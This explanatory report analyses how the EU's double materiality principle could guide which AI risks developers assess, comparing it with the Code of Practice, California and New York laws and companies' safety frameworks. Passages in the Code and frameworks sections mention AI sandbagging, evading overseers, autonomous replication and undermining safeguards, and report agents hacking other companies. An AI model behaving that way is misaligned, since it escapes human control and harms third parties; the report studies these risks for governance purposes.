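# Applying double materiality to decide which AI risks a developer must assess

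## What double materiality means

Double materiality is a principle of European corporate reporting for deciding which topics a company must cover in its sustainability report. A topic counts if the company's effects on people or the environment in that area are serious, or if the topic could affect the company's finances enough to influence investors and lenders. Companies apply the principle through a materiality assessment, in which they list candidate topics, score them and decide which ones count. AI developers similarly cannot study every conceivable risk from their models in depth, so they have to decide beforehand which risks get a full assessment, a step known as scoping. No rule requires them to use double materiality for scoping. Whether they could, and whether an outsider could check the result, depends on how each part of the materiality assessment works when the topics are AI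 risks, some of them catastrophic.

Two incidents show what the tests detect. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their revenue and press freedom. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with companies' securities filings and found no risk of this type in the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, before or after the incident. The filings contain no evidence that the episode cost Alphabet anything. Meta, by contrast, agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois privacy case over face recognition on Facebook. It shut the feature down in November 2021, eight months after a court approved the settlement.

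A test for harm to people would probably catch both cases, since news outlets lost their readers in one and Facebook users lost control of their privacy in the other. An investor-only rule, which tests for effects on the company's finances, would catch Meta's case but not the Turkish outlets'. Even Meta's case requires judgement, because investors weigh a loss against the size of the whole company, and Meta is very large. Under double materiality, both topics go on the list.

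### The two tests and the rule that joins them

The precise definitions are in the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), the EU rules for how companies carry out the assessment. The general standard is EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026). EFRAG is a non-profit association that advises the European Commission on reporting standards and drafts them for the Commission to amend and adopt.

A topic passes the impact materiality test if it relates to the company's material effects, harmful or beneficial, on people or the environment. These effects can be actual or potential, over the short, medium or long term, and can arise through the company's products and business relationships as well as its own operations. For an AI developer, that would include harm that customers cause with its models. The company judges actual harm by its severity, and potential harm by its severity and likelihood together.

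A topic is financially material if it has, or could reasonably be expected to have, a material influence on the company's financial position, performance, cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. The test also covers effects that accounting rules do not yet recognise as a liability or an expense.

An issue is material if it passes either test. Paragraph 35 of the standard allows for impacts that are material "exclusively from an impact perspective", with no financial consequence. Likewise, a developer that depended on a single chip manufacturer would have a financial risk to report even if the dependence harmed nobody. The standard has companies start with impacts in most cases, then ask which could turn into costs, and then look for financial risks from other sources.

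As MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Doubling Down on Impact Reporting* points out, many social and environmental harms have taken a very long time to become financially material, and companies applying the impact test are meant to identify them before that happens. Some defenders of a purely financial test think the impact test is redundant because harm to others eventually returns to the company as fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. But with a catastrophic risk, the company might see no financial effect until the catastrophe happens.

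### From investors to everyone else

Materiality began as an accounting rule that requires a company to disclose in its financial statements anything that could influence the decisions of investors and creditors. This can include environmental matters. *Double Materiality*, a Canadian primer from the Smith School of Business, gives the example of a rising chance of floods, which investors need to know about if flooding could damage the company's assets.

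By contrast, the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which publishes one of the most widely used sets of voluntary standards, asks companies to report their most significant impacts on the economy, the environment and people. The Smith School primer classes GRI under double materiality, while the draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society on AI, classes it under impact materiality alone. Impact materiality fits GRI's requirements better, although GRI has also endorsed double materiality as a principle.

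The European Commission combined the two perspectives under the name "double materiality" in its June 2019 guidelines on how companies should report climate-related information. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of December 2022 made the principle a legal duty, and the Commission adopted the first ESRS in July 2023.

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which the IFRS Foundation set up in 2021 to write a global baseline for sustainability reporting, kept its focus on information for investors. Investors including Allianz, Amundi, BNP Paribas, DWS and Schroders asked it to make double materiality central to its standards, according to Board Agenda's *Investors call for sustainability standards to take in double materiality* (2022). But the board's general standard covers only risks and opportunities that could affect a company's cash flows, access to finance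 or cost of capital. By contrast, three Chinese stock exchanges adopted double materiality for mandatory reporting in 2024.

### The law at the end of 2026

The EU has kept the principle but sharply reduced the number of companies that must follow it. The law firm Eubelius explains in *Omnibus I package* that the 2022 directive previously covered listed companies, as well as any large company that met two of three criteria: a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as the Omnibus directive, limits the duty to companies that exceed both €450 million in net turnover and 1,000 employees.

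The Commission also adopted revised ESRS in July 2026. According to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*, the regulation has been in force since 10 November 2026, and companies must follow it for any financial year that starts in 2027 or later. Companies may use the revised standards a year early. The revision cuts the mandatory items of information by more than 60% and simplifies the assessment. A company can now reach a conclusion about a whole topic from its business model, sector and geography, and needs to examine individual impacts only where the answer is not evident.

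Most large AI developers are American, so the directive's rule for foreign companies matters most. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the directive applies to non-EU companies with more than €450 million of turnover in the EU, and to their subsidiaries and branches with more than €200 million there. The directive does not name AI developers, so whether it covers them has to be inferred from those figures. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly qualify, since each sells many times that amount in the EU and runs large subsidiaries there. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to place, because coverage depends on how much a company sells in the EU and through which legal entity, not on its worldwide revenue. A European developer such as Mistral would have to exceed both the turnover and the headcount thresholds.

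The ESRS cover ten topics, including climate change, workers and consumers, but none specifically addresses AI, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. A company that finds a material topic outside the list has to write its own disclosure on it. In principle, a company within the law's scope that develops AI could already have to report on the misuse of its models in cyberattacks, for example, but only if the company itself found that topic material.

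### The assessment in five steps

ESRS 1 does not number the work in this way, but a company's assessment comes down to five tasks:

1. **List.** The company draws up candidate topics from its activities, products, suppliers and customers.
2. **Score harm.** It judges how severe each effect on people or the environment is and, where the harm has not yet happened, how likely.
3. **Score financial loss.** It combines the likelihood of each risk to its finances with the size of the possible effect.
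4. **Consult.** It takes in the views of affected stakeholders, meaning the people or groups whose interests its activities affect or could affect.
5. **Apply a cut-off.** It sets the score or judgement above which a topic counts, and keeps every topic that clears the bar on either test.

In practice the tasks overlap. For instance, the company is meant to use what affected people tell it when it scores harm. The score does not have to be a number, since the revised standards allow a qualitative analysis where that is enough to support a conclusion.

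### Deciding what to report and deciding what to investigate

The main difficulty in using this method to decide which AI risks a developer must assess is that the ESRS govern reporting and almost nothing else. Under paragraph 6 of EFRAG's ESRS 1, the standards "do not mandate behaviour" apart from behaviour related to reporting. Paragraph 57 repeats the point for due diligence, a company's process for finding, preventing and repairing the harm connected with its business. A developer could conclude that a risk is material, accurately report that it has done little about it, and still comply with the ESRS.

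Unlike reporting, scoping produces a list of risks that somebody will then spend weeks or months testing. Readers miss some information when a company wrongly leaves a topic out of a report, but if a developer makes the same mistake in scoping, nobody tests for the omitted risk, and the developer may release the model without knowing what the tests would have found.

The ESRS also uses a different order of work, with investigation before the materiality assessment. The results of due diligence and internal risk management feed into the materiality assessment, which sorts what the company already knows. The company may rely on reasonable information that it can get without undue cost or effort, and it need not search exhaustively. That is sensible for cobalt mined with child labour, one of the standard's examples, because a company can draw on evidence that others have gathered. But a developer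 learns whether a new AI model could help someone build a biological weapon largely by testing it. If the materiality assessment used only the information already to hand, it could exclude this risk for lack of evidence that only the full risk assessment would produce. No study has measured how often this would happen, but any version of the method used for scoping would need a rule for risks on which there is still little evidence.

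A smaller mismatch between the reporting rules and AI risk scoping is in how they should treat unnecessary items. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) records a deliberate change from telling companies that they were "not required to" report immaterial information to telling them that they "shall not", with a few exceptions, because padding hides what readers need. In scoping, an unnecessary item takes up staff time and computing power. For catastrophic risks, that is usually less harmful than missing a real risk, so a developer would want to lean towards inclusion.

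EU law imposes a duty to act through a separate instrument, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026), a paper on the environmental impact of AI, describes the directive as a step beyond reporting because it obliges large companies to identify, prevent and mitigate adverse impacts throughout their supply chains. The directive also covers far fewer companies than the reporting rules do. According to the National Law Review, its thresholds after the Omnibus directive are more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover.

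The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, comes closer to scoping in its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, published in February 2026. It recommends that businesses rank the most significant risks and impacts for action by severity and likelihood. This is roughly the impact half of double materiality, presented as advice on conduct and without a financial test. The guidance is voluntary, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the OECD deliberately did not prescribe which AI risks companies should put first. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from a civil-society network that had lobbied for stronger text, calls the failure to identify AI's human and environmental risks a serious gap. The criticism has some force for scoping, because a developer cannot rank risks it has not identified.

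### Who has proposed it for AI

Nobody appears to have proposed using double materiality to decide which risks an AI developer must assess, though several people have proposed related ideas, mostly about disclosure.

Partnership on AI's July 2026 draft comes nearest to applying double materiality to AI risks. It explains how companies can apply both tests to the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI, under whichever reporting standard they already use. Companies may rank impacts by how serious and widespread the harm is and whether it can be undone. For risks to the business, they may consider financial, operational and strategic effects. Both rankings can also take account of likelihood and the company's risk tolerance. This is recognisably the ESRS method applied to AI. But the draft also treats risk management and disclosure as "distinct activities", with the results of the first informing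 the second.

In May 2026 the organisation published a separate draft for risk management, the Corporate AI Risk Assessment Framework. According to Partnership on AI's *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management*, it identifies the issues a company should assess, and companies can build it into their existing materiality assessments. The framework is meant for the company as a whole rather than for individual AI systems. This is a difficulty for scoping, because a developer about to release a model needs to know what to test in that model. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, 2025) reviewed the formal reports of 25 technology companies and 25 others. It found that 84% covered the risk of breaking laws and regulations, 32% covered effects on the workforce and 6% covered effects on global or national security. The formal reports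 did not cover the risks of specific AI models. The paper cautions that not every topic is material for every company, so the low figures do not by themselves show that any company left out something it should have reported.

Another approach, in *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024), calculates a materiality score for each use of AI based on its risk, its impact and whether that impact reaches a single company, an industry or the whole economic system. Two thresholds then sort the scores into levels. This resembles scoping because it helps identify which uses need closer examination. However, the framework is for investors examining a company's uses of AI, and it treats a systemic risk as one that threatens the economic system.

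Others would keep only the investor test. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes governing AI through US securities disclosure and its standard of what matters to investors. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* presents investor materiality as an alternative to capability thresholds, which trigger oversight once a model can do certain dangerous things. The approach appeals because courts, boards and investors already know how to use the concept, and because companies can face legal liability for misleading statements.

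Among 1,901 AI incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' US filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. They could see only what companies disclosed, so they cannot tell whether the social harms never became costly to companies or whether companies did not disclose the cost. They think the first explanation is more likely, and conclude that getting companies to disclose such harms requires either double materiality or public authorities that make the harms costly to them.

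## How AI developers choose which risks to assess now

AI developers already have ways of choosing which risks to assess, so a materiality assessment would have to replace or add to them. In the EU, developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the AI Act. In the United States, California defines the catastrophic risks that the largest developers must manage, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Developers also choose risks themselves in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks. All of these methods select risks by the harm they could do to the outside world, and none has a counterpart to the financial materiality test.

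### The open search for systemic risks

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as relatively vague on how to do this. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies a procedure, in which a risk can reach a full assessment by two routes. Signatories run an open-ended search for systemic risks that could stem from their model, and they also assess four specified risks regardless of what the search finds.

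In the open search, a signatory lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment and concentration of power. It also considers serious incidents and near misses, evidence from similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The signatory then analyses the nature and possible sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

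Three characteristics are essential, because they come from the AI Act's own definition of systemic risk:

- The risk is "specific to high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a "significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the companies that build on its model to their users.

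The second item concerns the EU market as a whole, not the developer's accounts. Under the Act's definition, the impact can come from harm to people's health, safety or rights.

Six further characteristics count in favour of treating a risk as systemic:

- "Capability-dependent": the risk grows with the model's capabilities or may appear only at the frontier.
- "Reach-dependent": it grows as more people use the model.
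- "High velocity": it could materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- "Compounding or cascading": it could set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- "Difficult or impossible to reverse": the damage would persist without extraordinary effort, or permanently.
- "Asymmetric impact": a few people or events could cause disproportionate harm.

Some of the Code's items are close to impact materiality. Under the ESRS, the severity of a harm depends on how serious, widespread and reversible it is, and the Code's items on reach and reversibility overlap with much of this. Speed, chain reactions and asymmetry have no direct equivalent in the ESRS definition. They matter more for a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen than for most topics in a sustainability report, so a developer using the ESRS method would probably want to add them.

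The Code does not specify how many of the six characteristics a risk needs or how to weigh them against each other, so two developers can follow the procedure and reach different conclusions about the same risk. Non-consensual intimate images are one of the examples that signatories must draw on. The images spread widely, victims can rarely get rid of them for good, and one person can harm many others. But much weaker models can also produce them, so one developer could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it. Another might keep it because better models make the images more convincing and easier to produce.

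The Code is more helpful on risks with little evidence behind them. Signatories recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where data are still too limited for a complete assessment, and agree to consider current trends in AI research and adoption. They also look at 37 possible sources of risk in the model and its surroundings, including its ability to evade human oversight, a tendency to seek power and its number of users. A developer can therefore list a risk because of what a model might soon be able to do.

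### The four specified risks

Signatories have no discretion over the remaining part of the list, which consists of these four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
- Loss of control: humans could lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
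- Cyber offence: the model could enable "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could enable "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

A developer must assess these four risks even without evidence that they are likely or that its own model has the relevant capability, and it cannot rule one out before testing for it. A materiality assessment for AI could similarly treat a few risks as material from the start.

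The signatory then handles risks from either route in the same way. It writes scenarios of how the risk might materialise, gathers outside information, tests the model, maps the pathways to harm, estimates likelihood and severity, and monitors the model after release. It completes a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market, although it can reuse earlier work that still applies. The Code treats 20 business days or more of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods, with a team that has expertise in the particular risk.

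### Whether the fixed list is too short

Civil-society groups objected throughout the drafting that the fixed list neglected fundamental rights. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes effects on fundamental rights. One of the Act's recitals also mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. None of these were among the selected risks in the March 2025 draft.

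The groups were particularly worried about the consequences of making such risks optional. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) warned that outside assessments would cover only the risks providers chose to identify. Providers could also argue that they need not tell companies building on their models about optional risks they had not selected. In April, 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) added that the omission could mislead providers about their legal duties, and argued that risks to fundamental rights are specifically linked to how developers pre-train, set up and fine-tune their models. If that is right, a developer cannot leave those risks entirely to the companies that deploy the model.

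The final Code partly addresses these objections. The third draft offered the other risks "for potential consideration", whereas signatories to the final version must draw on them when compiling their list of risks. But the fixed list still has no separate entry for discrimination or privacy, and a developer can compile these risks and then drop them at the next step. The fixed list covers fundamental rights only through manipulation, which, according to the Code, could exploit people on the basis of protected characteristics.

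The case for a short list rests on the words "specific to" in the Act's definition. The experts who chaired the drafting say, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they wrote the chapter assuming only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They consider the core of the definition to be that a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and they urged the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to such risks. On this reading, biased hiring software is a serious problem, but other laws should deal with it because older and smaller models cause it too.

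This seems right about much ordinary discrimination, but it is a less convincing reason to leave rights off the list altogether. Some threats to rights do grow with capability. For example, a government could use a sufficiently capable model to read and analyse a whole population's messages, which would have been impractical with weaker models. The Code itself lists capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a possible source of systemic risk.

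There is also a practical argument for a short list, since each additional risk means weeks of specialist work. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the first draft from a company that hosts open AI models, criticises the list out of the same concern about resources, arguing that effort spent on the listed categories would probably leave too little for risks with better recent evidence. Both sides agree that resources are limited, but they disagree about whether to prioritise risks by catastrophic potential or by existing evidence. A materiality assessment would not settle this by itself, because the answer depends on how the developer scores a severe but uncertain harm.

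### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

American states have taken a narrower approach that uses numerical thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer qualifies if it has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including its affiliates' revenue.

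The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model takes one of a few specified actions. The table compares these actions with the Code's four risks.

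| | The Code's fixed list | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale attacks, including by human attackers | Attacks the model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
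| Manipulation | Distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers | No separate entry |
| Other conduct | None | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, if a human had done it and the model acted without meaningful oversight |
| Size of harm | No number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |

If a criminal gang used a model to help attack hospitals, with its own members directing each step, the attacks would come under the Code's cyber risk but apparently not under SB 53's. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that accumulates. If a model's bad medical advice killed one person in each of a hundred unconnected cases, no single incident would reach the threshold, even if the advice fitted one of the listed kinds of conduct.

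SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Its definition of catastrophic risk contains the word "material", which the law's list of definitions does not explain. The billion-dollar threshold applies to damage to anyone's property, so a developer could cross it without losing anything itself. A developer could also lose billions in a copyright lawsuit without creating a catastrophic risk.

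Descriptions of New York's RAISE Act can be confusing because the threshold changed after the governor signed it in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original figure of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The same law firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought the Act into line with California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes the amended definition, which has California's thresholds of more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

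The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), New York opened a portal in November 2026 where developers must register by 1 January, and fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive federal framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

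These definitions are easier for an outsider to apply than "significant impact" because they include a threshold of more than 50 casualties. But the threshold applies to a forecast, and two people can reasonably disagree about whether a model could contribute to 40 deaths or 400. The laws set only a minimum, so a developer may also assess risks such as disinformation or job losses, and it decides for its own reasons whether to include them.

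### How developers choose for themselves

The most detailed evidence on those reasons comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Six other companies, including Mistral, had made the same promise but not kept it.

OpenAI and Meta stand out in the study for publishing criteria for including a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (beyond what people could already do without advanced AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Impact materiality also considers severity and irremediability, and "plausible" is a weak version of its likelihood test. The "net new" criterion resembles both the Code's requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities and SB 53's exclusion for public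 information.

The "measurable" criterion fits poorly with the others because how easily a risk can be measured has little to do with how bad it is. It makes sense for a company that wants to set thresholds and test against them, but it could exclude a catastrophic risk because nobody has yet designed a good test for it. Requiring a risk to meet all five criteria also narrows the list, whereas double materiality requires it to pass only one test. Slow social harms would be especially likely to be excluded under the five criteria. The gradual concentration of economic power, for instance, is neither instantaneous nor clearly irremediable, and it is hard to measure in a single model.

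Google DeepMind's framework has the widest coverage of the twelve and is the only one to include all four areas the study looked for: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation, and the use of AI to automate AI research. It also covers instrumental reasoning, a part of the loss-of-control risk in which a model works out that evading its overseers would help it reach its goal. OpenAI divides the loss-of-control risk into long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. OpenAI scored 63% and Google DeepMind 43% on how well they classify known risks, the two highest results. Anthropic does better on explaining what it leaves out, although the study does not credit it with published inclusion criteria like OpenAI's.

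This comparison covers policies from 2025. Anthropic released the third version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. The study also cannot show whether OpenAI still applies all five criteria.

### Few developers explain what they leave out

Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% meant the company's framework did not mention the subject, and 10% meant the framework barely acknowledged it. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

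| Company | Overall | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 16% |

The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them, and the researchers call the benchmark aspirational. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%. The ranking also depends on what the researchers chose to measure. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, but their scores in this study are almost equal. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI,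 the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The findings on excluded risks are more useful for scoping than the totals. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for documenting why they left risks out. Most companies do not explain why they omit risks such as harmful manipulation or particular forms of loss of control. Even OpenAI and Meta, which publish their criteria, do not show how the excluded risks fail to meet them, so outsiders cannot trace how the criteria led to the final list.

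Cohere, a Canadian developer, is an exception because it gives a reason for leaving risks out. It excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and risks from autonomous or self-replicating models, on the grounds that research on their likelihood is limited in its "methodological maturity and transparency". Because Cohere states this reason, critics can challenge it by arguing that immature research is a reason to investigate a severe risk further, as the Code's precautionary principle implies. But Cohere had the lowest overall score, so explaining an exclusion is not enough to make a framework good.

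None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for a process to identify new kinds of risk, and none published the probability or severity scores it used to rank the risks it had identified. Nine of them monitor two to four areas of risk.

The study covers only what the frameworks contain, so a company's careful internal records of the risks it considered and rejected would not count in its favor. A company might also promise a thorough process and then ignore it. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities and add that outsiders cannot tell which is true without independent audits. The results are therefore good evidence that the public cannot check most exclusions, but weaker evidence that the companies made them carelessly.

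A materiality assessment could help with this gap by giving the developer a record of every risk that fell below the cut-off and the reason for each exclusion. But the record would help outsiders only if the developer let them see it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Among outsiders, the AI Office has the best chance of seeing such records. Signatories to the Code must give it unredacted copies of their frameworks within five business days of confirming them. Before releasing each model, they also send the Office a report that covers how they identified the risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The public may get only a summary.

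Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through the AI Office. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Following the Code helps a provider show that it complies with the Act but is not conclusive evidence, so the AI Office could in principle challenge a signatory's decision to leave a risk out of its assessment.

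The EU AI Office has limited capacity to check which risks developers leave out. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the Code of Practice's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit alone. Checking an omitted risk takes more expertise than reading a developer's tests, and possibly access to the model, because the office has to work out what the missing tests would have found.

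The Commission has so far concentrated on incidents that had already happened. In September, after OpenAI's agents had been involved in several incidents, a spokesperson warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, although lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Cyber offence and loss of control are on the Code's fixed list, so these cases mostly test how well developers assess and limit risks they already had to consider.

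The first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August, had a similar emphasis. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. She did not mention how developers decide which risks to assess. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and mitigate it. Those questions may have covered how developers decide which risks to assess. A developer that ignores a request can receive another, and then a fine.

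## Drawing up the list of candidate risks

A materiality assessment starts with a list of topics that might be material. A risk missing from this list is harder to notice than one scored too low, because critics have no score to dispute. The ESRS supply a starting list and require companies to add to it where it is incomplete. They also limit how hard a company has to look for additions, and those limits cause most of the difficulty with new AI models.

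### Ten topics, none of them about AI

The appendix to EFRAG's ESRS 1 lists the topics of ten standards. Five are environmental: climate change, pollution, water, biodiversity, and resource use. Four concern people: the company's own workforce, workers elsewhere in its value chain, affected communities, and consumers and end-users. The tenth is business conduct, which includes corruption, lobbying, and late payment of suppliers. The appendix is non-binding guidance and only one input to the assessment.

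Many everyday AI harms fit under these headings. A data centre's electricity use falls under the climate change topic, and the water used to cool it falls under the water topic. The topic of consumers and end-users includes privacy, the protection of children and non-discrimination, so it covers a chatbot that leaks personal data or gives a teenager dangerous advice. If a government customer used a model to track activists, the harm would belong under the civil and political rights of affected communities.

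Catastrophic risks fit the ESRS list less well. The ESRS group social harms by the victims' relationship to the company, whereas lists of AI risks usually group them by how the harm comes about. A pathogen designed with a model's help could kill employees, customers and people with no connection to the developer. The developer could file this risk under affected communities, which has an entry for security-related impacts. But the neighbouring entries concern land, housing, sanitation and the rights of indigenous peoples, so someone using the list to identify risks would be unlikely to think of pathogens.

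Paragraph 11 of the standard deals with such gaps. A company must write a separate disclosure even when the ESRS cover a material topic, if they do so in too little detail. It must also consider whether readers can compare its disclosure with those of other companies in its sector, and it may draw on other frameworks, such as GRI's sector standards.

However, the company first has to find the topic. The appendix tells companies to consider topics outside the list "where necessary" but does not explain how to find them. The law firm Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026) notes that the final text contains no assessment templates for particular sectors, although stakeholders had raised the matter. Two AI developers could therefore start from quite different lists and both comply.

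### Judging a whole topic or each impact

The revised standards offer two ways to decide which topics on the list are material. The top-down route, in paragraph 27, lets a company judge a whole topic from its business model, sector, geography and the features of its value chain, and look at individual impacts only where the answer is not evident. A developer that runs large data centres can conclude in this way that energy is material, and it can probably rule out invasive species just as quickly.

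On the bottom-up route (paragraph 28), the company starts with individual impacts, risks and opportunities. A developer might consider separately whether its model could write working malware for a novice, give a patient the wrong dose of a drug, or help a stalker find somebody's address. It would then group whatever proved material into topics. Companies may use one route for some topics and the other for the rest.

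The top-down route saves time because most companies resemble others in their sector. A new clothing company can learn about child labour and polluted rivers from decades of evidence about clothing companies. An AI developer has much less evidence to draw on. The software industry, if that counts as its sector, has no history of contributing to biological weapons. Geography is also less informative than it would be for a mine, since people in most countries can use the same model over the internet. Features of the value chain are more useful, particularly whether the developer publishes its models for anyone to download.

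The standard offers some protection by requiring a company to look closer when a topic's materiality is not evident, and by calling for more detail where this could reasonably change the conclusion. But a company applies both rules only to topics somebody has already raised, so they don't help with a harm nobody has thought of. A developer would do better to use the top-down route only for familiar matters such as energy and privacy, and the bottom-up route for anything that depends on what a new model can do.

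### How hard a company has to look

The ESRS do not require companies to search exhaustively, and allow them to rely on information available "without undue cost or effort". Companies need not assess every possible impact across their operations and value chain (paragraph 32).

Under the standard, whether a cost is undue depends on how it compares with the benefit of the information to readers of the report, given the company's size, resources and technical readiness. A large AI developer would therefore find it harder than a small one to argue that a cost is undue. The standard also treats some information as available by default, including the results of the company's own risk management, the experience of its peers and scientific research. A developer could not ignore its safety team's findings, or a dangerous capability that a rival had reported in a similar model.

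These rules work reasonably well for harms already on record, but badly when the information does not exist yet. Researchers have studied bias in hiring software for years, so a developer selling to recruiters can put discrimination on its list after a few hours of reading. But in 2024, a developer relying on sector data would have found little or nothing about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic later did.

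Developers also have an incentive to test their models less, because a short list is easier to defend when less information is available. According to the standard, more information should become available over time, and research by others partly fills the gap, but neither helps much with a capability that only the developer can discover.

The weighing of costs and benefits would also need to change. For scoping, the relevant benefit is to the people an attack could kill, who might gain a great deal from an expensive set of biological tests even if readers of a sustainability report might gain little.

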